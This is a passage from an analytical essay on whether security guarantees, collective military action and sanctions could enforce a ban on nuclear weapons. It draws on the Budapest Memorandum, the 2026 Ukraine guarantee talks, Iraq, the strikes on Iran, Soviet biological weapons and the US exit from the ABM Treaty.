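When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. According to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022), Ukraine asked for three things in exchange for giving up the warheads: compensation for their uranium, which Russia agreed to provide; money to dismantle the missiles and their bases, which the United States agreed to pay; and security assurances.

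Euromaidan Press (2014) traced the Budapest Memorandum to spring 1993, when the Clinton administration dropped its predecessor's hard line and offered to help settle the matter between Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine ratified the NPT in November 1994. On 5 December, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the memorandum, formally titled *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession* (1994). France and China gave similar assurances separately.

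The three powers reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not use force or economic coercion against it. They repeated their general promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, except in response to an attack made in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. They also promised to seek Council action, but only if aggression involved nuclear weapons. The summary in the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's entry *Budapest Memorandum* leaves out this condition, which makes the promise look much broader than it was.

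The wording of the promise also differed between languages. American diplomats chose "assurances" in English because they thought "guarantees" would imply a military commitment like NATO's. But the equally authentic Ukrainian and Russian versions use a word that usually means "guarantees". The Hungarian newspaper *Magyar Nemzet* reported at the time that the three powers had given Kyiv "security guarantees", according to Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. A Ukrainian reading the agreement in 1994 could reasonably have thought it promised more than the Americans intended.

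### What happened in 2014 and 2022

Russian troops seized Crimea in February and March 2014. Ukraine asked for the consultations it had been promised, and the American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not join them. President Putin argued that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, a new state had emerged with which Russia had signed no binding documents. On 15 March Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, supported by thirteen of the fifteen members, that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid.

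On 19 February 2022, with Russian forces massed on the border, President Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried and failed three times since 2014 to convene consultations under the memorandum, and would now try again. Russia invaded five days later, and the next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution demanding that it withdraw.

Russia clearly broke its promises to Ukraine, while the United States and Britain mostly kept theirs because they had promised so little. They had agreed not to attack or coerce Ukraine, to consult, and to go to the Security Council if it faced nuclear aggression. After 2022 they went well beyond that by supplying weapons, money and intelligence and imposing sanctions on Russia, but they did not send troops to fight, partly because of Putin's nuclear threats.

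The Budapest case is poor evidence that a promise to fight would fail, since nobody had promised to fight for Ukraine. Russia has not invaded any NATO member. But the case does count against relying on promises to consult or to go to the Security Council. It also shows that when rivals jointly guarantee a state's safety, one of them may turn out to be the attacker. A joint guarantee by the P5 would have the same flaw in a nuclear-free world, especially for states next to Russia or China.

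### The guarantee talks in late 2026

Ukraine and its supporters are now negotiating a stronger promise as part of a possible peace settlement. On 10 November 2026 the United States, Ukraine, NATO, the European Union and four European governments jointly called for credible guarantees (The New Voice of Ukraine, *EU, US and NATO press for Ukraine security guarantees*, 2026). Nine days later Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said Russia appeared willing to accept NATO-style guarantees for Ukraine after the war (Daily Sabah, *US says Russia open to NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine*, 2026).

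Russia contradicted him the next day. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said any form of "quasi-membership" in NATO for Ukraine was unacceptable, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Pushes Back Against U.S. Idea of NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) reported. Kushner still described Russia's willingness to discuss the idea as a major step forward.

Zelensky has questioned whether Ukraine and the United States mean the same thing by "NATO-style" guarantees, and has repeated that Ukraine would need foreign troops on its soil after the war, according to Meduza's *Zelensky questions whether Kyiv and Washington mean the same thing* (2026). He also said that Ukraine did not yet know who would belong to the collective, how it would defend Ukraine or whether it would be ready to repel an attacker. DeCamp's *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine*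 (2026) reports that Kushner agreed the guarantees had to be "specific, credible, and clearly documented".

On 26 November a source told the news agency RBC-Ukraine that the guarantees under discussion amounted to American support for a European contingent, which Russia opposed. Ukraine would prefer to join NATO and regards such guarantees, combined with a large army of its own, as "Plan B", according to Meduza's *Russia opposes granting Ukraine security guarantees modeled on NATO’s Article 5* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump team’s NATO-style Ukraine security proposal raises cautious hopes in Europe* (2026) reports that some European governments found the American offer encouraging but feared it would require concessions to Russia.

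Any American guarantee would go to Congress, which never voted on the Budapest Memorandum. Zoria's *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (2026) reported that Kushner also wanted a guarantee that nobody would be likely to need. Kyiv said on 23 November that it had yet to see a single commitment in writing. After Kushner and his fellow envoy Steve Witkoff briefed senators on 1 December, Senator Chris Coons, who is expected to chair the Foreign Relations Committee from January, said he still lacked a detailed grasp of "exactly what is on the table" (Meduza, *Witkoff and Kushner brief the Senate on Russia–Ukraine peace talks*, 2026). On 4 December, officials from Ukraine, NATO, the European Union and five European countries discussed the guarantees again, with American envoys taking part, and declared themselves "fully prepared" for talks with Russia (The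 Brussels Times, *Ukraine peace talks urged as EU, NATO, and US officials push*, 2026).

A state asked to dismantle its last nuclear weapons would probably ask the same questions as Zelensky. It would have more leverage to get answers, because it could refuse to disarm until it had them in writing.

### What Israel and India would want

Israel might offer to disarm in order to stop its neighbours from acquiring the bomb. According to Perkovich and Acton, it would first have to believe that the relevant states in the region were so open and cooperative that none would seek or keep weapons of mass destruction. It would also need to be almost certain that somebody would detect any state that tried. Finally, it would have to believe that it could defeat the violator itself or rely on the United States and other countries to deal with it effectively.

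A guarantee would help only with the last of these conditions, and Israel would probably want it in addition to its own forces. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Nine days later the United States joined in, though no treaty obliged it to, and bombed the enrichment plant at Fordow, which was too deep under a mountain for Israel's weapons to reach. This is encouraging for supporters of guarantees, since the United States did what Israel could not do alone. But Israel had to begin the war without a binding promise, and a government whose neighbour was days from a bomb could not safely wait nine days for help.

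Guarantees also need states willing to enforce them, and Raghavan did not expect India to join a coalition of enforcers. In their reply for the Carnegie Endowment, Perkovich and Acton suggested that he expected opposition to a permanent UN Security Council seat for India, and that India would not want to increase that opposition by linking the seat to enforcement. They asked how else anyone would enforce the disarmament that India itself advocates. They also worried that his alternative, control by all UN members, would make enforcement unreliable and slow.

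A guarantee would partly answer Raghavan's objection, because India could refuse to police the whole world and still promise to defend a small neighbour such as Bhutan. Such a guarantee would not help with the rivalries that matter most for disarmament. Pakistan would hardly accept protection from India, or India from China. Each would want a strong protector from outside the region, and for many states the only plausible candidate would be the United States.

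### Did alliances or nuclear weapons keep states from building the bomb?

The best argument for guarantees is that many states able to build nuclear weapons, including Germany, Japan, Australia and South Korea, have lived without them under American protection. South Korea is the most telling case, because its leaders began to doubt that protection. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions there, and fear of losing the alliance helped lead President Park Chung-hee to start a secret weapons programme. The United States pressed him hard to stop and threatened to withdraw its support, and the alliance's value to South Korea helped end the programme. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant the next year.

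Guarantees have not always worked. Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons while they belonged to NATO, and in 1961 President de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Pakistan was an American ally when it lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in the war of 1971, and it began its nuclear weapons programme a few weeks later.

A more serious objection is that the successful alliances were backed by nuclear weapons. The United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany throughout most of the Cold War and in South Korea until 1991, and it still promises to use its arsenal to defend its allies. We therefore cannot tell from these cases how well the same alliances would have worked without nuclear weapons.

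Guarantees made before 1945 offer partial evidence of how such promises might work without nuclear weapons, and they are not very reassuring. In March 1939 Britain promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence. Hitler invaded in September anyway. Britain and France kept their promises and declared war two days later, but they gave Poland almost no military help, and Germany and the Soviet Union had overrun it by early October. A state threatened by an illegal bomb would want more than a promise that its allies would eventually win.

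On the other hand, abolition would make it safer for a guarantor to keep its word. De Gaulle doubted that the Americans would defend Paris because they could have lost most of their own cities by doing so. A state breaking out of a ban would have no bombs at first and then only a few, so a guarantor that acted early would risk much less. It could therefore be more likely to act, even though its threat would be less frightening than a nuclear one.

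Whether a guarantee would be enough depends mainly on the violator. The United States could plausibly threaten a small or medium-sized state with a conventional defeat severe enough to deter it, but against a major power it would be threatening a long war that it might not win. Perkovich and Acton acknowledged that states now relying on nuclear weapons against a larger power would need to see a reliable way to deter or defeat it. The Indian scholar Rajesh Rajagopalan, writing in *Security in a World without Nuclear Weapons* (Atwood and Munro 2013), thought abolition could bring instability because nuclear weapons are the "great equalizer" for states with weaker conventional forces. Those states would need guarantees most, and their guarantors would face the strongest opponents.

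A guarantor can make its promise more believable by stationing troops in the threatened country. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied deterrence, pointed out that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but that its destruction would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Zelensky's demand for foreign troops follows similar reasoning.

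Other great powers would object to such guarantees, as Russia does now. Wu Chunsi, a Chinese contributor to the same volume, argues against alliances altogether and wants the major powers to build a more inclusive system of cooperation. Under Müller's concert of powers, each power would respect a secure region around the others, but many of the most worried states are in those regions. If the United States kept enough troops and aircraft abroad to reassure Poland and Japan, it would also give Russia and China a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

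## Could a collective military response defeat a state that breaks out?

Guarantees and treaty penalties both depend on the belief that, if other measures failed, states without nuclear weapons could win a war against the violator.

### The case for optimism

Perkovich and Acton imagine how a cold-blooded analyst might reassure a government nervous about dismantling its last weapon. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a breakout before the violator finished a bomb. Even if they did not, the violator would have only a few bombs, because other states would discover and stop a larger programme before it produced many usable weapons. Modern air forces could blunt an attack, as could missile defences if the treaty allowed them and they worked. Conventional missiles and aircraft could destroy some of the violator's bombs on the ground. The violator would have few friends,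 and the states it threatened could mobilise far greater forces and, if necessary, rebuild their own nuclear weapons.

Perkovich and Acton also thought a small arsenal would be of little use for aggression. They read the historical record as showing that nuclear weapons help a state deter or defeat an attack on itself, but do not let it seize and keep foreign land. A ruler who broke out to conquer a neighbour would therefore gain less than he hoped.

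The fighting at Kargil in 1999 fits this claim. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Indian troops fought their way back up, and Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. But India also had nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence about a war in which only the aggressor has them.

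### Roberts's renegade

Brad Roberts thought this picture was too benign. In his view, Perkovich and Acton worried too much about a cheat with a bomb hidden in the basement and too little about a state that openly brandishes its bombs and then sets out to coerce or attack others. They had given such a renegade little more than a paragraph. He asked:

- Would citizens of the major powers be willing to confront it without nuclear weapons of their own?
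- Could conventional forces alone deter it?
- Could they defeat it fast enough to save the millions who might die in a longer war?

Roberts also warned that a new kind of aggressor might appear during the decades of disarmament. The "rogue states" of his time had mostly attacked their neighbours and their own citizens, but a revolutionary government might use nuclear threats to redraw borders much more widely or to spread an ideology. He noted that some members of al-Qaeda had written of a nuclear-armed caliphate that would remake the world order.

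A renegade could threaten the governments that host the coalition's bases, without having to frighten the coalition's strongest power. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States spent more than five months building up forces, mainly in Saudi Arabia, before it attacked. If Iraq had had three nuclear bombs, it could have threatened Riyadh throughout that time. The Saudi government might still have let the Americans in, since it feared that Iraq would invade it next, but the risk would have been much larger.

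Perkovich and Acton thought the United States might "react in extreme ways" if it had lost one or more cities and feared losing others. A coalition could win such a war and still leave the world far worse off than the breakout had.

### Did nuclear threats help Russia take land?

Russia's war in Ukraine is the best recent test of the claim about conquest. When President Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. In September, with his army losing ground, he said he would use every available weapon to defend Russian territory and that this was "not a bluff". Nine days after that he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, so the threat now covered land his troops had just taken.

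The threats did not stop Ukraine from fighting or Western governments from arming it. Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson on 11 November 2022, six weeks after Putin annexed it. In August 2024 they invaded Russia and held part of the Kursk region for months. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in either case.

But Russia's nuclear threats helped keep stronger armies out of the war. NATO governments refused to send troops to fight or to close Ukraine's airspace to Russian aircraft, and President Biden said in March 2022 that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III. The United States did not let Ukraine fire long-range American ATACMS missiles into Russia until November 2024. At the end of 2025, Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine.

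Perkovich and Acton were right that nuclear weapons cannot hold land by themselves, since that takes soldiers, mines and artillery. But Russia's soldiers could hold Ukrainian land partly because no state stronger than Ukraine came to push them out. That is a serious problem for collective enforcement, which depends on stronger states joining the fight.

Outsiders would have less to fear from a violator in a nuclear-free world than from Russia, which has thousands of warheads, so more of them might be willing to fight. But they would have no nuclear weapons to threaten the violator with in return.

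In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned of "catastrophic consequences" if Russia used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. A week later David Petraeus, a former CIA director who was no longer in government, said he expected the United States and its allies to respond with conventional weapons, destroying the Russian forces in Ukraine and sinking the Black Sea Fleet. Roberts had asked whether a conventional threat could be frightening enough to deter nuclear use, and this suggests that it can. But Russia also knew that the United States could answer any further nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, which the enforcers Roberts had in mind could not do.

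### Could the enforcers destroy the bombs or shoot them down?

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 Scud ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Coalition aircraft hunted the mobile launchers throughout the war, but a later study for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Surveillance has improved greatly since then. In June 2025 Israel said it had put about half of Iran's launchers out of action in twelve days, though Iran was still firing on the last morning.

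Israel also said that it had intercepted 86 per cent of Iran's ballistic missiles. That rate is good against conventional warheads, but a defence against a few nuclear warheads would need a much higher one. The table gives the chance that at least one missile gets through, assuming that each interception succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Nuclear missiles fired | 86% intercepted | 95% intercepted | 99% intercepted |
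|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 36% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 53% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 78% | 40% | 10% |

Defenders would probably fire more interceptors at a missile they thought was nuclear, which would raise the chance of stopping it. The violator could respond by firing ordinary missiles at the same time or by putting a bomb on a ship. Even five nuclear weapons would give a cautious government reason to stay out of the war.

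Enforcers would therefore much prefer to attack before the violator had a bomb. But Perkovich and Acton point out that air strikes on a state days from a bomb would work only if the attackers knew where the weapons plant was.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq is the clearest case of a coalition defeating a state and then disarming it, although the coalition went to war to free Kuwait. The Security Council authorised force in November 1990, the air campaign began on 17 January 1991, and the fighting ended six weeks later.

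Iraq had promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons but was secretly trying to build them. After Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in hidden plants that other governments knew little about. When the 1991 air war started, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

In April 1991 the Council adopted Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with its longer-range missiles, under international inspection. Sanctions would continue until it complied. Iraq resisted from the start. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to drive off inspectors who were photographing a truck convoy. The trucks carried calutrons, electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, which foreign intelligence agencies had missed. In September, Iraqi guards held an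 inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the weapons programme.

The inspectors won most of these confrontations because the Council backed them and the United States was ready to bomb again. In 1992 the inspectors had Al Atheer, the main weapons-development site, blown up. By February 1994 the IAEA had shipped the last of Iraq's bomb-grade uranium out of the country, and Iraq never restarted the programme.

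Roberts's renegade would be a harder opponent than Iraq. Iraq had no bomb, and its army had just lost a war. Its attempt to annex a neighbour had also united the Council against it, at a moment when the Soviet Union was cooperating with the United States. But Perkovich and Acton recall that in the mid-1990s Council members disagreed about how hard to press Iraq, even though many intelligence services believed it was still not complying fully. Sanctions had also become harder to defend because they had impoverished ordinary Iraqis. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing their work, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

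### The invasion of 2003

The inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, after the Council had unanimously given Iraq a final chance to comply. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain could not get the Council to authorise an invasion, but they invaded anyway on 20 March, with smaller contingents from Australia and Poland, and took Baghdad three weeks later.

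After searching Iraq for well over a year, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in autumn 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis died before the United States withdrew in December 2011.

Iraq was partly responsible for the mistake. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present, so it could not later prove they were gone. It also hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, and few governments were inclined to believe its denials.

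The coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 had ample military power to remove a government that was building illegal weapons, but Iraq was not building them. This is a problem for Perkovich and Acton's proposal that governments should act on the balance of probabilities. Many officials in early 2003 thought that Iraq probably had some banned weapons, and they could have justified the war under that standard. A safer rule would forbid an invasion while inspectors have access and are making progress. That rule would delay enforcement, however, and enforcers might not have time to wait if a state were days from a bomb.

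The war also made it harder to win support for later uses of force. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the British parliament voted against joining air strikes on Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, told members that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion.

### The strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The Security Council had not authorised the attack, which Israel had been preparing for months.

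Israel and later the United States destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's other enrichment plants in twelve days. Israel destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz, one of two where Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The United States dropped its heaviest conventional bombs on the other, Fordow. The attackers also wrecked buildings at Isfahan, including an unfinished plant for turning enriched uranium into metal, the form used in a bomb's core. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years.

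Inspectors can no longer account for uranium that Iran enriched to 60 per cent, which would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It fits in containers about the size of a diver's tank, so a few trucks could move it. CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site* reports that highly enriched uranium is probably buried at the underground plant at Isfahan.

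The IAEA (2025) told its board in November that, since the ceasefire, inspectors had visited many of the Iranian sites that were not bombed, and that Iran would have to do more before full inspections could resume. Iran did not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a far larger scale. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck Natanz a second time. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases, and blocked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The IAEA had to stop all its fieldwork in Iran. The IAEA (2026) told its board that by early June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station, and had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the nuclear material at the bombed sites.

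In June, the two governments agreed on a memorandum to end the war. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships.

In August the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged that Iran still had "many capabilities" (Gardenswartz, *Nuclear watchdog chief warns Iran maintains ‘many capabilities’*, 2026). PBS News found that Iran probably still had material and machinery it could use to make weapons (*Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran’s ‘essential denuclearization’*, 2026). In November the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, although President Trump had repeatedly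 said he had obliterated it (Scripps News, *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program*, 2026).

Iran has since ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026) and has raised the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent (Stephen, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). On 13 November the IAEA said in a confidential report seen by Reuters that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

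Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran has lost the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about and, as far as anyone can tell, has not built a bomb. Nobody can show that Iran would not have built one if Israel and the United States had not attacked. But before June 2025 inspectors could measure Iran's most highly enriched uranium, and now they do not know where all of it is. If Iran wanted a bomb, a small hidden plant and part of that stock might be enough to make one.

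Iraq and Iran differ most in what happened after the bombing. In 1991 the air campaign missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites, but inspectors then went in and destroyed what remained. In 2025 the attackers knew where Iran's main plants were and hit them, but nobody could make Iran let the inspectors back. Bombing can destroy a known plant and delay a weapons program by a year or two. Accounting for the nuclear material requires people on the ground, which means either the government agrees to let them in or troops control the site.

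Al Bawaba's *Two Weeks on the Ground* (2026) reports President Trump's account of an abandoned plan to send troops into Iran to seize the uranium, which he said would take two weeks. That is a long time to hold ground in a hostile country, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. A state with even one or two finished bombs would have plenty of time to use them, which is the danger Roberts had in mind when he asked about speed.

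The war has also severely tested public support. By November the Pentagon put the war's military cost at $48.3 billion. Oil cost about $96 a barrel that month, according to CBS News, up from about $72 just before the war. Most Americans opposed the war, and many observers thought it had contributed to the Republicans' heavy defeat in that month's congressional elections. On 12 November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran, but acknowledged that the war was not over.

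Americans would probably be more willing to fight a state that had openly built a bomb after every country had given up nuclear weapons, but that state could also kill far more of them. The experience of 2026 suggests that a government could start such a war without much public support but would struggle to sustain it.

### An international nuclear force

If citizens would not confront a nuclear-armed renegade state unless their own side also had nuclear weapons, the world could collectively keep a few. Several writers have proposed this. Perkovich and Acton examine the most detailed version, which the American analyst Roger Speed published in 1994.

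Speed's force would form in stages. At first the nuclear-armed states would keep small arsenals but hand decisions about using them to the Security Council, which would decide by majority vote, with the permanent members keeping their vetoes. In the final stage the states would transfer their remaining weapons to an international force that reported to the Council. Its operators would maintain the weapons and manage their targeting. The force would exist only to deter, and possibly retaliate against, an outlaw state that had secretly kept or built nuclear weapons, and the permanent members would give up the veto for that purpose.

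A state that hid its last few warheads while everyone else disarmed, or that built new ones, would gain little because the international force would have nuclear weapons too. The force would also give the conventional armies confronting such a state something like the nuclear backing that NATO had when it dealt with Russia over Ukraine.

Perkovich and Acton did not think the plan was plausible. They could hardly imagine a nuclear-armed state handing its weapons to an international body while states still competed with one another. Each state that gave up an arsenal would almost certainly demand an equal say in running the force, and that would include India, Pakistan and Israel, which Speed had left out. The plan would also require amending the NPT or overriding it with a new treaty.

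States without nuclear weapons would also have doubts. Some would worry about who controlled the weapons and fear that an international body might be more willing to use them than a national government. Others would fear that the body would never agree to use them, so the weapons would deter nobody. This second fear seems better founded, given how long the Council has taken to agree on much milder measures.

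Some country would also have to host the weapons, as Ukraine hosted Moscow's after 1991, and its government might try to seize them in a crisis. Spreading them among many countries would limit how many any one government could take, but would give more governments a chance to seize some.

Perkovich and Acton concluded that the plan could work only if the eight states they counted trusted one another enough to give up control of their weapons, and if the P5 also gave up their vetoes. They argued that by then the states would have resolved almost all the problems that nuclear weapons are supposed to solve. They expected the nuclear-armed states to insist instead on keeping the ability to rebuild their own weapons.

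## What can be done if the violator is a major power?

Iraq and Iran were both much weaker than the states that attacked them. In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell pointed out that Perkovich and Acton had not considered a great power breaking the ban. He argued that if Russia did so, no other country, not even the United States, could stop it except by building nuclear weapons again.

Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese general who also replied to Perkovich and Acton, likewise asked whether anyone could impose sanctions on the United States or use force against it, and he plainly thought not. He expected the greatest uncertainty about enforcement to come from the United States and Russia, because they have the most material for rebuilding a bomb. He thought a breakout by a state that had never had nuclear weapons would be serious, but that other states could deal with it.

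Both men were describing major-power defection, in which a state as strong as the enforcers breaks an agreement or leaves it. Taking away the violator's veto would not solve this problem, because other governments would still have to carry out the punishment.

### Would a major power have a reason to cheat?

Perkovich and Acton had noted that smaller states would hesitate to punish a great power, but in *What's Next?* they accepted the criticism that the problem deserved more attention. They also considered the possibility that major powers would be the least likely to break the ban, because their conventional forces could deter attacks on themselves and their allies.

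They saw two difficulties with this argument. First, if the United States, Russia and China did not each feel secure with their conventional forces, one of them might be tempted in a crisis to do something that raised doubts about its compliance. Second, the argument is circular. It assumes the stability that would make cheating unlikely, since major powers would not give up their nuclear weapons until their relations and military balances were stable.

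The circularity would matter less if stability lasted. But a ban has to survive for decades after the last warhead is gone, and Russia broke its Budapest Memorandum promise to respect Ukraine's borders after nineteen years. The argument also fits some major powers better than others. The United States has the strongest conventional forces in the world, while Russia relies on nuclear weapons partly because NATO's conventional forces are stronger than its own.

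Perkovich and Acton cited the Soviet Union's breach of the ban on biological weapons and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as cases that weigh against trusting major powers.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspection from the British draft. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme.

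The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and an island in the Aral Sea for open-air tests. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, estimated that about 70,000 scientists and technicians worked on biological weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. By 1987 the programme could make 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to.

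The Soviet Union hardly needed biological weapons to deter an attack, since it had thousands of nuclear warheads and one of the largest armies in the world. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, partly explains why it developed them anyway. Soviet biology had fallen behind Western biology, and Soviet scientists decided to "play the military card" to get genetic engineering established in their country. Suspicion of the United States may also have contributed. American agencies had fed Soviet intelligence false reports that the United States was still making biological weapons, though Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the reports did not affect the Soviet decision.

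Scientists and officials inside a government can want a weapons programme for reasons that have little to do with the country's safety, and a secure government can still approve it. This weakens the argument that strong states have little reason to cheat.

The response was slow. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1984, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. But the United States could prove little until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the system.

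*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin documents to trace what happened next. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not raise the subject. They had German reunification and Gorbachev's weakening position to discuss. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested privately in Moscow. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still using talking points denying that the Soviet Union had any biological weapons.

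By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. They did not announce sanctions. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia became the first government to use that procedure in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a secret biological weapons programme. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

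President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western governments had more success when they paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research and helped to convert Biopreparat's sites, which gave foreign visitors access to them. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

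In 2005 the U.S. State Department charged that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association (2005). The biological part of its 2025 compliance report still had a separate section on Russia (U.S. State Department, 2025).

A nuclear ban would have inspectors, which the biological convention lacks, and a uranium enrichment plant is harder to disguise than a vaccine factory. The Soviet biological weapons program is therefore weak evidence about whether a major power could hide a bomb, but better evidence about what other governments do once they know of a violation. The United States and Britain had a well-informed witness to the program and still put other business with Moscow first.

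The case also bears on Pan's proposal to outlaw nuclear weapons first, as governments had done with biological and chemical weapons. He thought this would make it easier to bring violators to justice. Perkovich and Acton pointed out in reply that Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s despite a long-standing ban, and that the major powers did practically nothing to punish it.

### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

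A major power can also leave a treaty legally. The 1972 ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The two governments feared that if one built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

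President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The American note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states and groups, and did not accuse Russia of anything. Under the treaty, each government judged for itself whether its supreme interests were in danger, so Russia had no legal way to contest the decision.

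Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the U.S. withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, thought Moscow held back partly because it did not expect an American missile shield soon and wanted better relations with Washington.

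Putin also stayed calm because, he said, Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences, so the American decision did not threaten its security. In a nuclear-free world, a state whose rival left the ban would have no such arsenal and could not safely treat the withdrawal as just a mistake. Even with its arsenal, Russia did not simply accept the American withdrawal. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a response to it.

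Negotiators could require more than a state's own declaration before it leaves a nuclear ban. But such a rule would only make a great power's exit illegal, and other states would still need some way to punish that state.

### Punishing Russia without the Security Council

The sanctions on Russia since 2022 are the best modern test of whether other states can punish a permanent member of the Security Council when the Council cannot act. Russia's offence was an invasion, not a nuclear breakout, but a permanent member could veto Council action in either case.

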